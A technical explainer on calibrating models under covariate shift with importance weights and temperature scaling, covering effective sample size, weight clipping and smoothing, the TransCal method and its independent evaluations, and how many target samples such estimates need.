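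The ESS in the first row looks excellent only because the penalty has made the weights nearly equal. Clipping the largest weights flattens them further, and normalizing them to average 1 hides how small they were. The fit is then nearly the same as an unweighted one. Afrin and Shihab report this pattern, with a median AUROC of 1.0 and a median ESS of 23.9 out of 24.

A short calculation shows how little such weights can do. The weights change the estimated accuracy by their covariance with correctness, which can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For weights that average 1, therefore,

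|change in estimated accuracy| ≤ CV · √(a(1 − a)),

where a is the source accuracy. An ESS of 23.9 out of 24 means a CV of 0.065, so the weights can change the estimated accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. In the easy/hard example the estimate has to fall from 0.84 to 0.66. Any weights that achieve this have an ESS of at most 81% of n. A large correction is impossible without some loss of effective sample size.

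### Reading ESS together with AUROC

An ESS close to n is reassuring only if source and target texts are hard to tell apart. The developer therefore needs the domain classifier's AUROC on held-out texts, where overfitting can't inflate it. This estimate is still unreliable when the held-out set is small. With 24 source and 16 target texts, its standard error is about 0.09 even if both come from the same distribution.

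The AUROC puts a ceiling on the ESS of correct weights for any pair of distributions, normal or not. Sort the source texts by weight and give each a rank between 0 and 1. The AUROC of the best classifier, A, is the average rank after weighting, because the weighted source has the same distribution as the target. For A above 2/3, the weights that achieve this average with the smallest mean square are zero at low ranks and rise in a straight line over the top 3(1 − A) of the texts. Their mean square is 4/(9(1 − A)), so

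ESS/n ≤ 2.25 · (1 − A).

The ceiling on ESS is 45% at an AUROC of 0.8, 22.5% at 0.9 and 2.25% at 0.99. A weaker classifier has a lower AUROC, which only raises the ceiling. If a developer finds a held-out AUROC of 0.99 and an ESS of 90%, the weights are almost certainly wrong. Exact weights could give this result if the source sample happened to contain none of the heavily weighted texts, but they would then average well below 1 before normalization.

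| Held-out AUROC | ESS close to n | ESS far below n |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | The features show little shift, so weighting changes little | The classifier has probably fitted noise |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | The weights are too flat, perhaps from a strong penalty or clipping | Normal, if enough examples remain |
| Near 1 | The weights are wrong and correct almost nothing | The weights have collapsed, or the target is a small part of the source |

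An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the domains are alike, since the features may leave out whatever makes the target harder. In the bottom right cell, either the target is a small part of the source or the weights have collapsed, and reading the most heavily weighted source texts helps to tell which. If the target is a small part of the source, many of these texts will clearly resemble it and have similar weights. After a collapse, a few unrelated texts will have nearly all the weight.

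### Do the weighted features match the target?

The weights should make the source resemble the target in every feature, not only in the loss. For any feature f of the input,

E_source[w(x) · f(x)] = E_target[f(x)].

The developer can check this without labels or the covariate shift assumption. In the easy/hard example, hard questions should make up 80% of the weighted source. With nearly equal weights, their share stays near 20%, so the check reveals a failure that ESS alone does not detect.

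When the feature is the constant 1, this check is the same as the earlier one, that the unnormalized weights average 1. Wang and colleagues use this known average to reduce the variance of their estimate. The check detects a collapse like the one in the example above, where the average was far below 1, but it can't detect complete flattening, because a classifier with an extremely strong penalty gives every text a weight close to 1.

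More informative features include text length, topic and, most importantly, the model's own confidence, because the temperature acts on it directly. Some of the features should be ones the weighting method did not use. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights to make its own features match, so agreement on those features is not evidence that the weights are good.

Some mismatch is due to chance. If each feature is scaled to unit standard deviation, the difference between the weighted source mean and the target mean has a standard error of about √(1/ESS + 1/n_target). For an ESS of 30.8 and 250 target texts, this is 0.19, so a difference of 0.3 would be unremarkable. Even with correct weights, about 38 of 768 features will have differences larger than two standard errors.

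Matching averages also can't show that the model is equally accurate on similar texts in both domains, which was the problem in Penso and Goldberger's clip-art example.

### A bootstrap interval for the temperature

The ESS describes the weights, but the developer needs to know how uncertain T is. A bootstrap estimates this by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data:

1. Draw as many source examples as there are in the original set, with replacement, and do the same for the target texts.
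2. Retrain the domain classifier with cross-fitting and compute new weights. Keep all copies of a text in the same fold, or the classifier will score texts it has trained on.
3. Fit T.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the fitted temperatures.

Keeping the original weights and resampling only the labeled examples is faster, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the weights. If several questions share a passage, the developer should resample whole passages, because answers about the same passage aren't independent. For the same reason, Afrin and Shihab resampled whole judges and whole domains when computing their confidence intervals.

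With exact weights, the expected 95% intervals for the easy/hard example can be calculated directly. The right temperature is 3.31.

| Labeled source examples | Exact weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 to no upper limit | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 to 5.2 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 1.4 |

With 100 examples and exact weights, the interval has no upper limit because it includes weighted accuracies below 0.5, which no temperature can match when every score is 0.9. Such an interval is easier to read in terms of 1/T or the rescaled confidence, which remain finite.

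Equal weights give much narrower intervals, but they are all centered on the wrong temperature. Resampling can't add kinds of text that the source lacks, and it can't reveal that the classifier has flattened the weights. In a related objection, Chatterjee and Diaconis call the variance observed in the sample an inherently unreliable way to judge importance sampling.

### Stability across seeds

The last check is to keep the data fixed and retrain the domain classifier with different random seeds. For a neural network, the seed affects the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Regularized logistic regression has a single best solution, so the seed matters mainly by changing how the data is divided into folds.

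The temperature should change much less between seeds than between bootstrap samples. If it changes about as much, the result depends heavily on arbitrary details of training, as it probably did in Park and colleagues' transfer from MNIST to SVHN.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem on Office-Home. In the transfer from art to product images, their weighted method without its variance reduction gave an average ECE of 12.1% over ten runs, with a spread of 2.5 points. A developer who trained the classifier only once would not see this spread.

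Afrin and Shihab split their data with ten different seeds and found that none of their main conclusions depended on the original split. This suggests that the conclusions were not due to chance, but a heavily regularized classifier will produce the same nearly equal weights, and the same wrong temperature, with every seed.

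## Limiting the influence of large weights

When a few examples dominate the fit, the developer can shrink their weights. The temperature then depends less on chance, but it is biased away from the right value for the target because the weighted examples no longer match the target's mix. Remedies differ in how much bias they add and in whether they reduce the influence of large weights at all.

### Normalizing

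Normalizing divides every weight by the sum of the weights, as in the "self-normalized" estimator defined in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). This helps when the developer wants to estimate the model's error rate on the target. Suppose that 200 source questions in the easy/hard example happen to include 50 hard ones instead of the expected 40. The model gets 20 of the hard questions and 15 of the 150 easy ones wrong. Dividing the weighted errors by 200 gives (20 × 4 + 15 × 0.25)/200 = 0.419, above the true target error rate of 0.34. But the extra hard questions also raise the sum of the weights to 237.5, and dividing by that gives 0.353.

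The normalized estimate is slightly biased in small samples, because it is a ratio of two random quantities. With 100 questions, the bias in this example is about 0.2 percentage points. Normalizing multiplies every weight by the same constant, so it doesn't change the fitted temperature or the ESS. Wang and colleagues point out that a few bad examples with very large weights still dominate after normalizing.

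### Clipping and flattening

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. *Pathfinder* (2021), which presents a method for Bayesian computation, credits a 2008 paper by Ionides with showing that clipping lowers the variance of a weighted estimate. Flattening raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting λ = 0 makes them all 1.

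The table shows the results of both methods on the easy/hard example, where the right temperature is 3.31. The last two columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fitted confidence, in percentage points, with 100 and 1,000 labeled source examples. These errors are computed from a large-sample approximation.

| Weights | Hard and easy | Fitted confidence | T | ESS (out of 100) | Error, 100 examples | Error, 1,000 examples |
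|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 and 0.25 | 0.66 | 3.31 | 31 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 and 0.25 | 0.70 | 2.59 | 42 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 64 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| None | 1 and 1 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 100 | 18.4 | 18.0 |

A higher ESS doesn't necessarily give a better temperature. With 100 examples, clipping at 2 is marginally better than using the full weights, and flattening is worse than either. Above about 130 examples, the full weights are better, because more data reduces the random error but not the bias from shrinking the weights. These comparisons assume the weights are exact. If the classifier has overestimated the largest ones, shrinking them can also bring them closer to their true values.

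The cap is hard to choose. Afrin and Shihab set it at the 95th percentile of the weights, which would change nothing here because 20% of the questions share the largest weight. A fixed cap leaves the same bias however many examples the developer collects, but the bias can disappear if the cap grows with the labeled set, for instance in proportion to the square root of its size. The drop in the sum of the weights after clipping shows how much the cap has removed. In the table, the sum falls from 100 to 60, so the clipped weights leave out 40% of the target.

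Flattening the weights to w^λ makes the weighted source examples resemble a distribution proportional to p^(1−λ) · q^λ, which lies between source and target. With λ = 0.5, half of the weighted questions are hard, compared with 20% in the source and 80% in the target. In the normal model from the previous section, flattened weights correspond to a population shifted by λδ instead of δ, and the ESS becomes n · exp(−λ²d²). For the 768-dimensional example, λ = 0.5 raises the ESS of 10,000 examples from about 5 to about 1,470. The resulting temperature is much more stable, but it suits inputs halfway between the two domains rather than those in the target.

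### Relative ratios

The weights in the normal model have no upper limit. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that such ratios are common even in simple cases. The paper proves that they can be estimated with nearly the best achievable worst-case error, but this depends crucially on how quickly large weights become rare.

A relative ratio avoids the problem by comparing the target with a mixture of target and source instead of with the source alone:

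w_α(x) = q(x) / (α·q(x) + (1 − α)·p(x)) = w(x) / (α·w(x) + 1 − α).

The relative density ratio w_α can never exceed 1/α, so α = 0.1 limits every weight to 10. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the idea to Yamada and colleagues and uses it because a bounded function is easier to estimate. The formula w = (1 − α)·w_α/(1 − α·w_α) converts w_α back to the ordinary density ratio w, but the converted weights again have no upper limit.

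A developer who already has a domain classifier can compute the relative ratio with almost no extra work. If α is the target's share of the pooled texts, Bayes' rule gives w_α(x) = c(x)/α, where c(x) is the classifier's probability that x comes from the target. Raising c from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the relative weight by about 1%, whereas it roughly doubles the ordinary weight.

In the easy/hard example with equally large sets, c is 0.8 for hard questions and 0.2 for easy ones, so the relative weights are 1.6 and 0.4. A hard question counts four times as much as an easy one and the temperature is 2.00, the same as with λ = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the temperature is 2.95 and the ESS is 35 out of 100. The relative weights would be correct for labeled examples drawn from the mixture, but these examples come from the source, so the bias remains even with unlimited data.

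### Pareto smoothing

Clipping gives all the largest weights the same value. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, instead replace them with values from a smooth curve, a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution describes how quickly large values become rare, with a shape parameter k that is higher when extreme values are more common. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) lists the steps for n weights:

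1. Select the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n. This is 20 weights out of 100, or about 95 out of 1,000.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them.
3. Replace them with the values expected under the fitted distribution.
4. Lower any weight that now exceeds the largest original weight to that weight.

Vehtari and colleagues report a lower mean squared error with this method than with plain or truncated weights. The fitted k also serves as a warning, because the fitted distribution has infinite variance if k is at least 1/2 and an infinite mean if k is at least 1. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the target's standard deviation is twice the source's, k is 0.75, so a fit to enough examples can reveal the infinite variance that the ESS does not show.

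Pareto smoothing was developed for Bayesian computation, where the two densities are usually known up to a constant. With a domain classifier, a strong penalty lowers k even when the weights are wrong. The method also assumes that the weights vary continuously, so it makes no sense for the two-valued weights of the easy/hard example.

### Fewer dimensions

Estimating the ratio from fewer features can make the weights less extreme. If each of 768 features shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, keeping only 50 of them reduces the squared distance between the domains from 7.68 to 0.5 and raises the ESS from 0.05% to 61% of n.

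However, reducing the number of dimensions does not by itself raise the ESS. In the normal model the weight depends only on δ·x, so using this single feature gives exactly the same weights and the same low ESS as using all 768. More generally, an invertible transformation leaves the density ratio unchanged. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) makes this point about invertible neural networks, which cannot bring two distributions any closer.

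The weights become more even only if the representation discards some of the difference between the domains. As with any representation, the features to keep are the ones that predict errors. Automatically compressing the embedding may not keep them, because it keeps whatever varies most.

### Intermediate distributions

When source and target are very easy to tell apart, a classifier learns little about how large the ratio is. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and addresses it with a chain of intermediate distributions, p₀, p₁, …, p_m, that leads from the source (p₀) to the target (p_m). The ratio between the two ends is the product of the ratios between neighbors:

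w(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) · p₂(x)/p₁(x) · … · p_m(x)/p_(m−1)(x).

A separate classifier estimates each factor. In the 768-dimensional example, placing three equally spaced distributions between the original two lowers the best AUROC from 0.975 to 0.69 for each of the four classifiers, so each compares distributions that overlap well. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* uses a single multi-class classifier for all the steps.

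According to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), the drawback of using intermediate ratios is that each one adds its own estimation error. If each of four ratios is 10% too high, for example, their product is 46% too high.

Telescoping differs from the other remedies in that it can make the weights more accurate, but accurate weights may still be very uneven. Even if all four ratios in this example were exact, 10,000 source examples would have an ESS of about 5. The developer would also have to construct the intermediate examples. For text, they could blend a source embedding with a target embedding, but the result may not correspond to any real text.

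### How TransCal works

TransCal, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines flattening with a technique for reducing variance. They developed it mainly for image networks that had already gone through domain adaptation. It has six steps:

1. Freeze the adapted network and compute its features for the source and target inputs.
2. Resample the source or target set until both are the same size, train a logistic regression to tell them apart, and use its odds as weights.
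3. Raise the weights to a power λ.
4. Compute the weighted ECE on held-out source examples.
5. Correct this estimate with two control variates, explained below.
6. Find the T and λ, with λ between 0 and 1, that together give the lowest corrected estimate.

Wang and colleagues chose ECE because it measures calibration alone, unlike the Brier score, and because log loss can overemphasize extreme probabilities. But they write ECE as an average of losses on single examples, which it isn't, so the target-risk identity doesn't directly apply.

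They describe λ as a way to reduce bias. They rely on a bound like the one from Park and colleagues, in which the error of the weights can grow with (M + 1)⁴, where M is the largest weight. Flattening lowers the largest estimated weight, but it doesn't change the true weights, which the bound must also cover. Exact weights cause no bias, so flattening them only adds some, as the fall from 3.31 to 2.00 in the easy/hard example shows. Flattening can reduce bias only when the estimated weights are too extreme.

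### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that varies together with the one being estimated. If it comes out too high in a sample, the estimate is probably off as well, and one can correct for this. Let u be the original estimate and t a control variate with mean τ. The corrected estimate is

u* = u + η(t − τ),

which has the same mean as u for any constant η. Its variance is

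Var(u*) = Var(u) + 2η·Cov(u, t) + η²·Var(t).

The variance is lowest at η = −Cov(u, t)/Var(t), where it equals (1 − ρ²)·Var(u) and ρ is the correlation between u and t. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by 36%.

TransCal's first control variate is the average weight, which should be 1. In the sample above with 50 hard questions instead of 40, the average weight is 1.1875 and the unnormalized error rate is 0.419. The best η in the easy/hard example is −0.42, so the corrected error rate is 0.419 − 0.42 × 0.1875 = 0.34, which is exactly the true value. The exact match is luck, because the model's error rates on easy and hard questions matched their expected values in this sample. On average, the correction removes 34% of the variance, slightly more than normalizing does.

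The second control variate is the model's accuracy on the source examples. Wang and colleagues set its mean to the model's confidence, since the two are equal for a perfectly calibrated source model.

Both means can be wrong in practice. In the easy/hard example, the average weight after flattening with λ = 0.5 is 0.8 instead of 1. The source accuracy in that example is 0.84, while the confidence is 0.90. Any reduction in variance from the corrections then comes with a bias that remains even with unlimited data.

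The corrections stabilized the results for the transfer from art to product images mentioned earlier, which used networks adapted by a method called MDD. With both control variates, the spread over ten runs fell from 2.5 points to 0.8, and the average ECE fell from 12.1% to 11.4%. Using only the control variate based on the average weight gave the lowest ECE, 9.6%, but a spread of 1.5 points.

### TransCal on images

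The main experiment used Office-Home with networks adapted by the CDAN method. The published averages seem to contain a mistake. They are meant to cover nine transfers, but the columns appear to have shifted in the rows for the corrected networks, so one of the nine numbers is itself an average. The last column of the table gives averages recalculated from the individual results for all twelve transfers.

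| Method | Published average ECE (%) | Average over all 12 transfers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| Plain T | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Park and colleagues | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| TransCal without λ | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| TransCal without control variates | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| TransCal | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| T from target labels | 6.2 | 6.2 |

TransCal still outperforms plain temperature scaling, but by 2.5 points instead of 3.3, and its result is much worse than the one with target labels. It does better than plain temperature scaling in 8 of the 12 transfers. Most of the gain comes from the control variates, and with λ alone the method does worse than plain temperature scaling.

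The gains were larger with other networks. On VisDA, with a network adapted by the MCD method, plain temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 25.7% to 23.2%, while TransCal lowered it to 7.8%. TransCal also improved the log loss. For the MDD networks on six Office-Home transfers, the average was 2.00 with plain temperature scaling, 1.66 with TransCal and 1.56 with target labels.

### TransCal on product reviews

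Wang and colleagues also tested text classifiers that judge whether an Amazon review is positive or negative. The reviews cover books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gives twelve transfers from one category to another. Average ECE was 16.7% without correction, 9.2% with plain temperature scaling, 5.9% with TransCal and 2.2% with target labels.

TransCal beat plain temperature scaling in ten transfers and tied in one. It did worse in the transfer from books to DVDs, where its ECE was 8.0%, compared with 5.9% for plain temperature scaling.

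About 70% of TransCal's total advantage came from the four transfers from electronics or kitchen appliances to books or DVDs. Plain temperature scaling made calibration worse in all four. From electronics to books, for example, it raised the ECE from 11.3% to 17.1%, while TransCal lowered it to 7.7%. These results are encouraging for text, but the task has the same two labels in every domain. Judging whether a language model's free-form answer is correct is a much less uniform task.

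### What a learned λ optimizes

TransCal chooses λ by minimizing the estimated ECE, but λ also changes the weights used in that estimate. Each value of λ weights the data to represent a different population, so a low estimated ECE may only mean that this population is easy to calibrate. In the easy/hard example, where every answer has a confidence of 0.9, some temperature gives a weighted ECE of zero for any λ. The pairs λ = 0 with T = 1.33, λ = 0.5 with T = 2.00, and λ = 1 with T = 3.31 all reach zero, although only the last temperature is right for the target.

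The choice can also be clearly wrong, as in the earlier variant where the model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to easy questions and 0.90 to hard ones, with accuracy still at 90% and 60%. The table gives the temperature with the lowest weighted ECE for each λ, using normalized weights. It assumes exact weights, an unlimited sample, separate bins for the two kinds of question, and no control variates.

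| λ | T | Estimated ECE | True ECE on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.048 | 0.190 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.117 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 5.42 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

A joint search over T and λ selects λ = 0, where the estimated ECE is lowest. This discards the correct weights and gives the model more than three times the calibration error it would have at λ = 1. The estimate is lower on the source's mix because easy questions dominate it, and one temperature can calibrate them exactly while leaving the few hard ones miscalibrated.

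Wang and colleagues observe that different networks reach their lowest estimated error at different values of λ and conclude that no fixed value would work. But this observation is about the estimated error, not the actual error on the target. Adding λ to the control variates lowered the true ECE in 7 of the 12 Office-Home transfers and raised it in the other 5.

It would be safer to choose λ without looking at the calibration error, for example by taking the largest λ that leaves an ESS of at least 100. In the easy/hard case with 1,000 examples, the full weights have an ESS of 308, so this rule would leave them unchanged.

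### Independent comparisons

Later tests of TransCal gave less consistent results. Penso and Goldberger ran it with Wang and colleagues' code, while Hu and colleagues tested it on networks adapted by six methods. The table gives average calibration errors in percent. The VisDA row for Penso and Goldberger uses bins with equal numbers of samples, and the other rows use ordinary ECE.

| Test | No correction | Plain T | TransCal |
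|---|---|---|---|
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, CDAN+E | 31.3 | 16.8 | 22.1 |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, DANN+E | 29.9 | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, DANN | 24.1 | 13.7 | 29.7 |
| Penso and Goldberger, VisDA, three networks | 31.6 | 22.9 | 38.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, Office-Home, six networks | 17.0 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Hu and colleagues, Office-31, six networks | 11.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
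| Hu and colleagues, VisDA, six networks | 16.2 | 12.7 | 7.2 |

On VisDA the two comparisons reach opposite conclusions. Both papers propose a rival method, so a bias against TransCal wouldn't explain the disagreement.

The temperatures that Penso and Goldberger report explain some of the failures. In the three transfers from product images with the CDAN+E networks, TransCal chose temperatures between 0.95 and 1.03, which make almost no correction, while the best temperatures were between 2.24 and 3.49. Wang and colleagues' own results show a similar failure in the transfer from product images to clip art, where TransCal lowered the ECE only from 42.1% to 40.4%, while plain temperature scaling lowered it to 32.9%.

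In Hu and colleagues' Office-Home tests, TransCal beat plain temperature scaling for all six networks on clip art, the target with the lowest accuracy, but lost in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other three targets. One would expect this pattern if TransCal tended to choose higher temperatures than plain scaling in these tests, since only a hard target needs them.

TransCal's results also varied from network to network on DomainNet, a larger set of images in several styles. For a network adapted with the BNM method, TransCal lowered the ECE from 24.3% to 5.9%, while plain temperature scaling lowered it to 15.6%. For two networks that were already fairly well calibrated, TransCal raised the ECE from 8–9% to 21–24%.

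## How much unlabeled target data is needed

More unlabeled target texts let the developer estimate the weights more accurately. How accurately the developer can then fit the temperature T with those weights depends on the labeled source examples, especially those that resemble the target. If there are too few of these, collecting more target texts doesn't help.

### One known feature

In the easy/hard example, source and target differ only in their share of hard questions. Suppose the developer collects 50 target questions and can tell which are hard. The share of hard questions is 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057. The model's accuracy is 0.3 lower on hard questions, so the standard error of the estimated target accuracy is 0.3 × 0.057 = 0.017. An estimate one standard error too high or too low changes the fitted temperature from 3.31 to about 3.0 or 3.7.

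The labeled source examples add their own error. With n labeled source examples and m unlabeled target texts, the variance of the estimated target accuracy is approximately

0.77/n + 0.0144/m.

The table gives the resulting standard error in percentage points.

| Labeled source examples | 50 target texts | 500 target texts | Unlimited target texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
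| 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With 100 labeled examples, even unlimited target texts hardly reduce the error, because only about 20 of those examples are hard questions and they carry 80% of the weight. The labeled source examples and the unlabeled target texts contribute equally to the error when the developer has about 54 labeled examples for every target text. With fewer labeled examples than that, the shortage of labels contributes more.

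Estimating the weights adds almost no error here. With unlimited target texts and 100 labeled examples, the error is slightly below the 8.9 points calculated earlier for exact weights, because estimated weights adjust to the number of hard questions that happen to be in the source sample.

### Rare features

Estimating the weight for a rare feature requires more target texts. Suppose 5% of target texts contain computer code, compared with 1% of source texts, so a source text with code should get a weight of 5. The relative standard error of the 5% estimate from m target texts is √(0.95/(0.05 × m)), which is 44% for 100 texts and 10% for 2,000. Even if the developer knows the source frequency exactly, an error of one standard error puts the weight at 2.8 or 7.2 with 100 target texts, and at 4.5 or 5.5 with 2,000.

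A bad estimate of one such weight has little effect on the temperature, because the weight applies to only 5% of the target. If the model's accuracy is 40 points lower on texts with code, error in the weight gives the estimated target accuracy a standard error of 0.9 points with 100 target texts and 0.2 points with 2,000. A set of 1,000 labeled source examples contains only about ten with code. If the model gets about half of them right, having so few examples contributes a separate standard error of 0.8 points, which more target texts don't reduce.

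The errors become serious when a weight depends on many rare features. If words occur independently, a text's weight is the product of one ratio per word. For a text with 20 words that each occur in 5% of target texts, the combined error is typically a factor of about 7 with 100 target texts and about 1.5 with 2,000.

### Hundreds of features at once

Embeddings have the same problem. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, the squared distance between the source and target averages is 7.68. Suppose the developer knows the source average exactly and estimates the target average from m texts. Each dimension adds 1/m to the expected squared error, for a total of 768/m. With 100 target texts, the expected error is also 7.68, so the estimated shift contains as much noise as signal.

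The noise doesn't necessarily bias the temperature. If the model's accuracy depends on only one direction in the embedding, the estimated shift in that direction has a standard error of 1/√m, however many other dimensions there are. The noise in the other 767 dimensions makes the weights more uneven and lowers the ESS to about n · exp(−7.68 − 768/m). The table compares this with keeping only 50 features, which gives n · exp(−0.5 − 50/m).

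| Unlabeled target texts | ESS/n, 768 features | ESS/n, 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00002% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0.05% | 61% |

With 768 features and 10,000 labeled source examples, the effective sample size (ESS) would be only about 5 even with unlimited target texts. The weights would then be exact, but the ESS would stay low because hardly any source examples resemble the target.

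### Perfect separation by chance

A linear classifier with many features can separate source from target perfectly even if there is no difference between them. Thomas Cover's counting theorem, from the 1960s, gives the exact probability that N texts with k features are linearly separable when every way of labeling them "source" or "target" is equally likely. It equals the probability of getting at most k heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, provided the texts are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than k of them.

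For k = 768, the classifier can separate any 769 texts, however the developer labels them. It can separate about 99% of all labelings of 1,450 texts, half of those of 1,538, and about 1% of those of 1,630. If source and target come from the same distribution, the labels are unrelated to the features, so a classifier with fewer than about 1,450 training texts will almost certainly reach a training AUROC of 1.0. Perfect separation at these sizes therefore gives no information about whether the domains differ.

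Cover's count can also underestimate how many texts are needed. Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution if the training texts are separable. For normally distributed features, *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) finds a sharp threshold in the ratio of features to texts, above which a finite solution is unlikely to exist. The threshold is 1/2, as in Cover's theorem, if the two classes are equally common and don't differ. It falls to 0.255 if the classes don't differ but one makes up 90% of the texts. With 768 features, the developer then needs about 3,000 texts, 300 of them from the smaller class. In simulations with 4,000 data points and this imbalance, a finite solution always existed at ratios below 0.24 and never above 0.28.

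The threshold also falls as the true difference between the classes grows. Adapting Candès and Sur's formula to the 768-dimensional example, with sets of equal size, gives a threshold of about 0.157, which corresponds to about 4,900 texts. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from normal to elliptical distributions, a broader family that includes some with heavier tails. Real embeddings may fit neither description, so these counts are only a rough guide.

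The theorem casts doubt on Afrin and Shihab's use of a median AUROC of 1.0 to support the view that source and target had no usable overlap in their representation. They trained each domain classifier on 24 source and 16 target questions, using single words and two-word phrases as features. Forty short questions usually contain many more than 40 distinct words and phrases. Afrin and Shihab did not cross-fit, and if they computed the AUROC on the training questions, it would probably have been 1.0 even for two random halves of the same dataset. Some of their domains, such as arithmetic problems and programming tasks, surely do differ in vocabulary, but an AUROC from 40 training texts can't show by how much.

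### What regularization and fewer features change

When the training texts are separable, the penalty on the coefficients largely determines the size of the weights, and it reduces noise and true shift together. In the 768-dimensional example with 100 target texts, multiplying the estimated shift by 0.5 minimizes the expected squared error, lowering it from 7.68 to 3.84. On average, the weighted source then moves only halfway to the target, as it does after flattening the weights with λ = 0.5.

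More target texts allow a weaker penalty. In this example, the best factor rises from 0.5 with 100 texts to 0.91 with 1,000. The developer should choose the penalty again, by log loss on held-out texts, whenever the target set grows substantially, because the old penalty would preserve bias that the new texts could remove.

Using fewer features reduces the number of target texts needed. A linear classifier can separate half of all labelings of 1,538 texts with 768 features, but only of 102 texts with 50. The noise in the estimated shift falls from 768/m to 50/m, so one fifteenth as many target texts give the same total error. Unlike a penalty, using fewer features doesn't shrink the estimated shift in those that remain. Finding which features predict the model's mistakes requires labels, which the target texts lack. The developer can use labeled source examples for this, but should fit T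 on different ones.

### How loose the guarantees are

Park and colleagues' bound multiplies the domain classifier's excess Brier score, the amount by which it exceeds the lowest possible score, by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest weight. For U = 10 the factor is 14,641, so keeping this part of the bound below 0.01 requires an excess below about 0.0000007. In the easy/hard example, a developer who knows only that no weight exceeds 10 would need roughly 320,000 texts, half of them from the target, to reach this precision, although 50 target texts are enough for a useful temperature.

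*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* gives sufficient sample sizes for a closely related task, which is to estimate, to within ε, the target average of a bounded quantity such as correctness. When the weights come from logistic regression, the sample size is proportional to B⁴ · D/ε⁸, where D is the number of parameters and B measures the distance between the domains, so halving ε multiplies it by 256. The paper describes this as the first theoretical guarantee for weights from logistic regression. It doesn't show that this many samples are necessary, so fewer may be enough.

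Stronger assumptions greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If both distributions are normal and close to each other, the requirement in the same paper is proportional to k²/ε² for k features, or to k/ε² if the features are also uncorrelated and have equal variance. The linear dependence on k in the second case is consistent with the calculation above, where the noise in the estimated shift was 768/m.

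In a result for kernel mean matching, large weights increase the sufficient number of labeled source examples but not of unlabeled target examples. If no weight exceeds B, source examples in proportion to (MB/ε)² and target examples in proportion to (M/ε)² are enough, where M measures how complicated the estimated quantity is as a function of the features and ε is the allowed error. For B = 10, the source requirement is 100 times the target requirement, apart from constants.

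This result comes from *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (2012), which claims an advantage over a simpler method. The simpler method trains a model on the source to predict the quantity, then averages its predictions over the target. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* notes that this method needs about the same numbers of examples if its model can represent the quantity. A developer could therefore also train a predictor of correctness on the labeled source examples, average its output over the target texts, and compare the result with the weighted accuracy. If the two estimates clearly disagree, at least one is unreliable.

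### Hard cases in theory

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the required number of examples can grow without limit even under very favorable conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the details. Covariate shift holds, no importance weight exceeds 2, and the target labels are either all 1 or all 0. A single labeled target example would settle the question. Without one, no method can achieve an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if source and target examples together number fewer than

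√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N),

where N is the number of possible inputs. For ε = δ = 0.1 and a billion possible inputs, this is about 24,500 examples.

The developer must find out which labeled source examples resemble those in the target. If the inputs have no structure, the developer learns this only when the same input appears in both samples. As in the birthday problem, this takes about √N examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. The result also applies to temperature scaling if a label of 1 means that the model's answer is right, because a developer who could estimate target accuracy to within less than 0.5 could tell whether the model is right on all target inputs or wrong on all of them.

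Assuming that similar inputs have the same label helps only in low dimensions. The survey also gives a minimum number of examples for inputs in a unit cube. If inputs less than half a unit apart must share a label, the minimum is about 190 examples in 10 dimensions and about 660 billion in 50. These are worst cases. Real text domains usually differ in patterns that a classifier can learn from far fewer texts.

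Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the examples can be unlabeled. Their method divides the input space into small boxes, discards every labeled source example in a box without target inputs, and trains on the rest. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension, which increases the number of unlabeled target examples the method needs but not the number of labeled ones.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that even with infinitely many examples from both domains, a learner knows the labels only for inputs that occur in the source domain.

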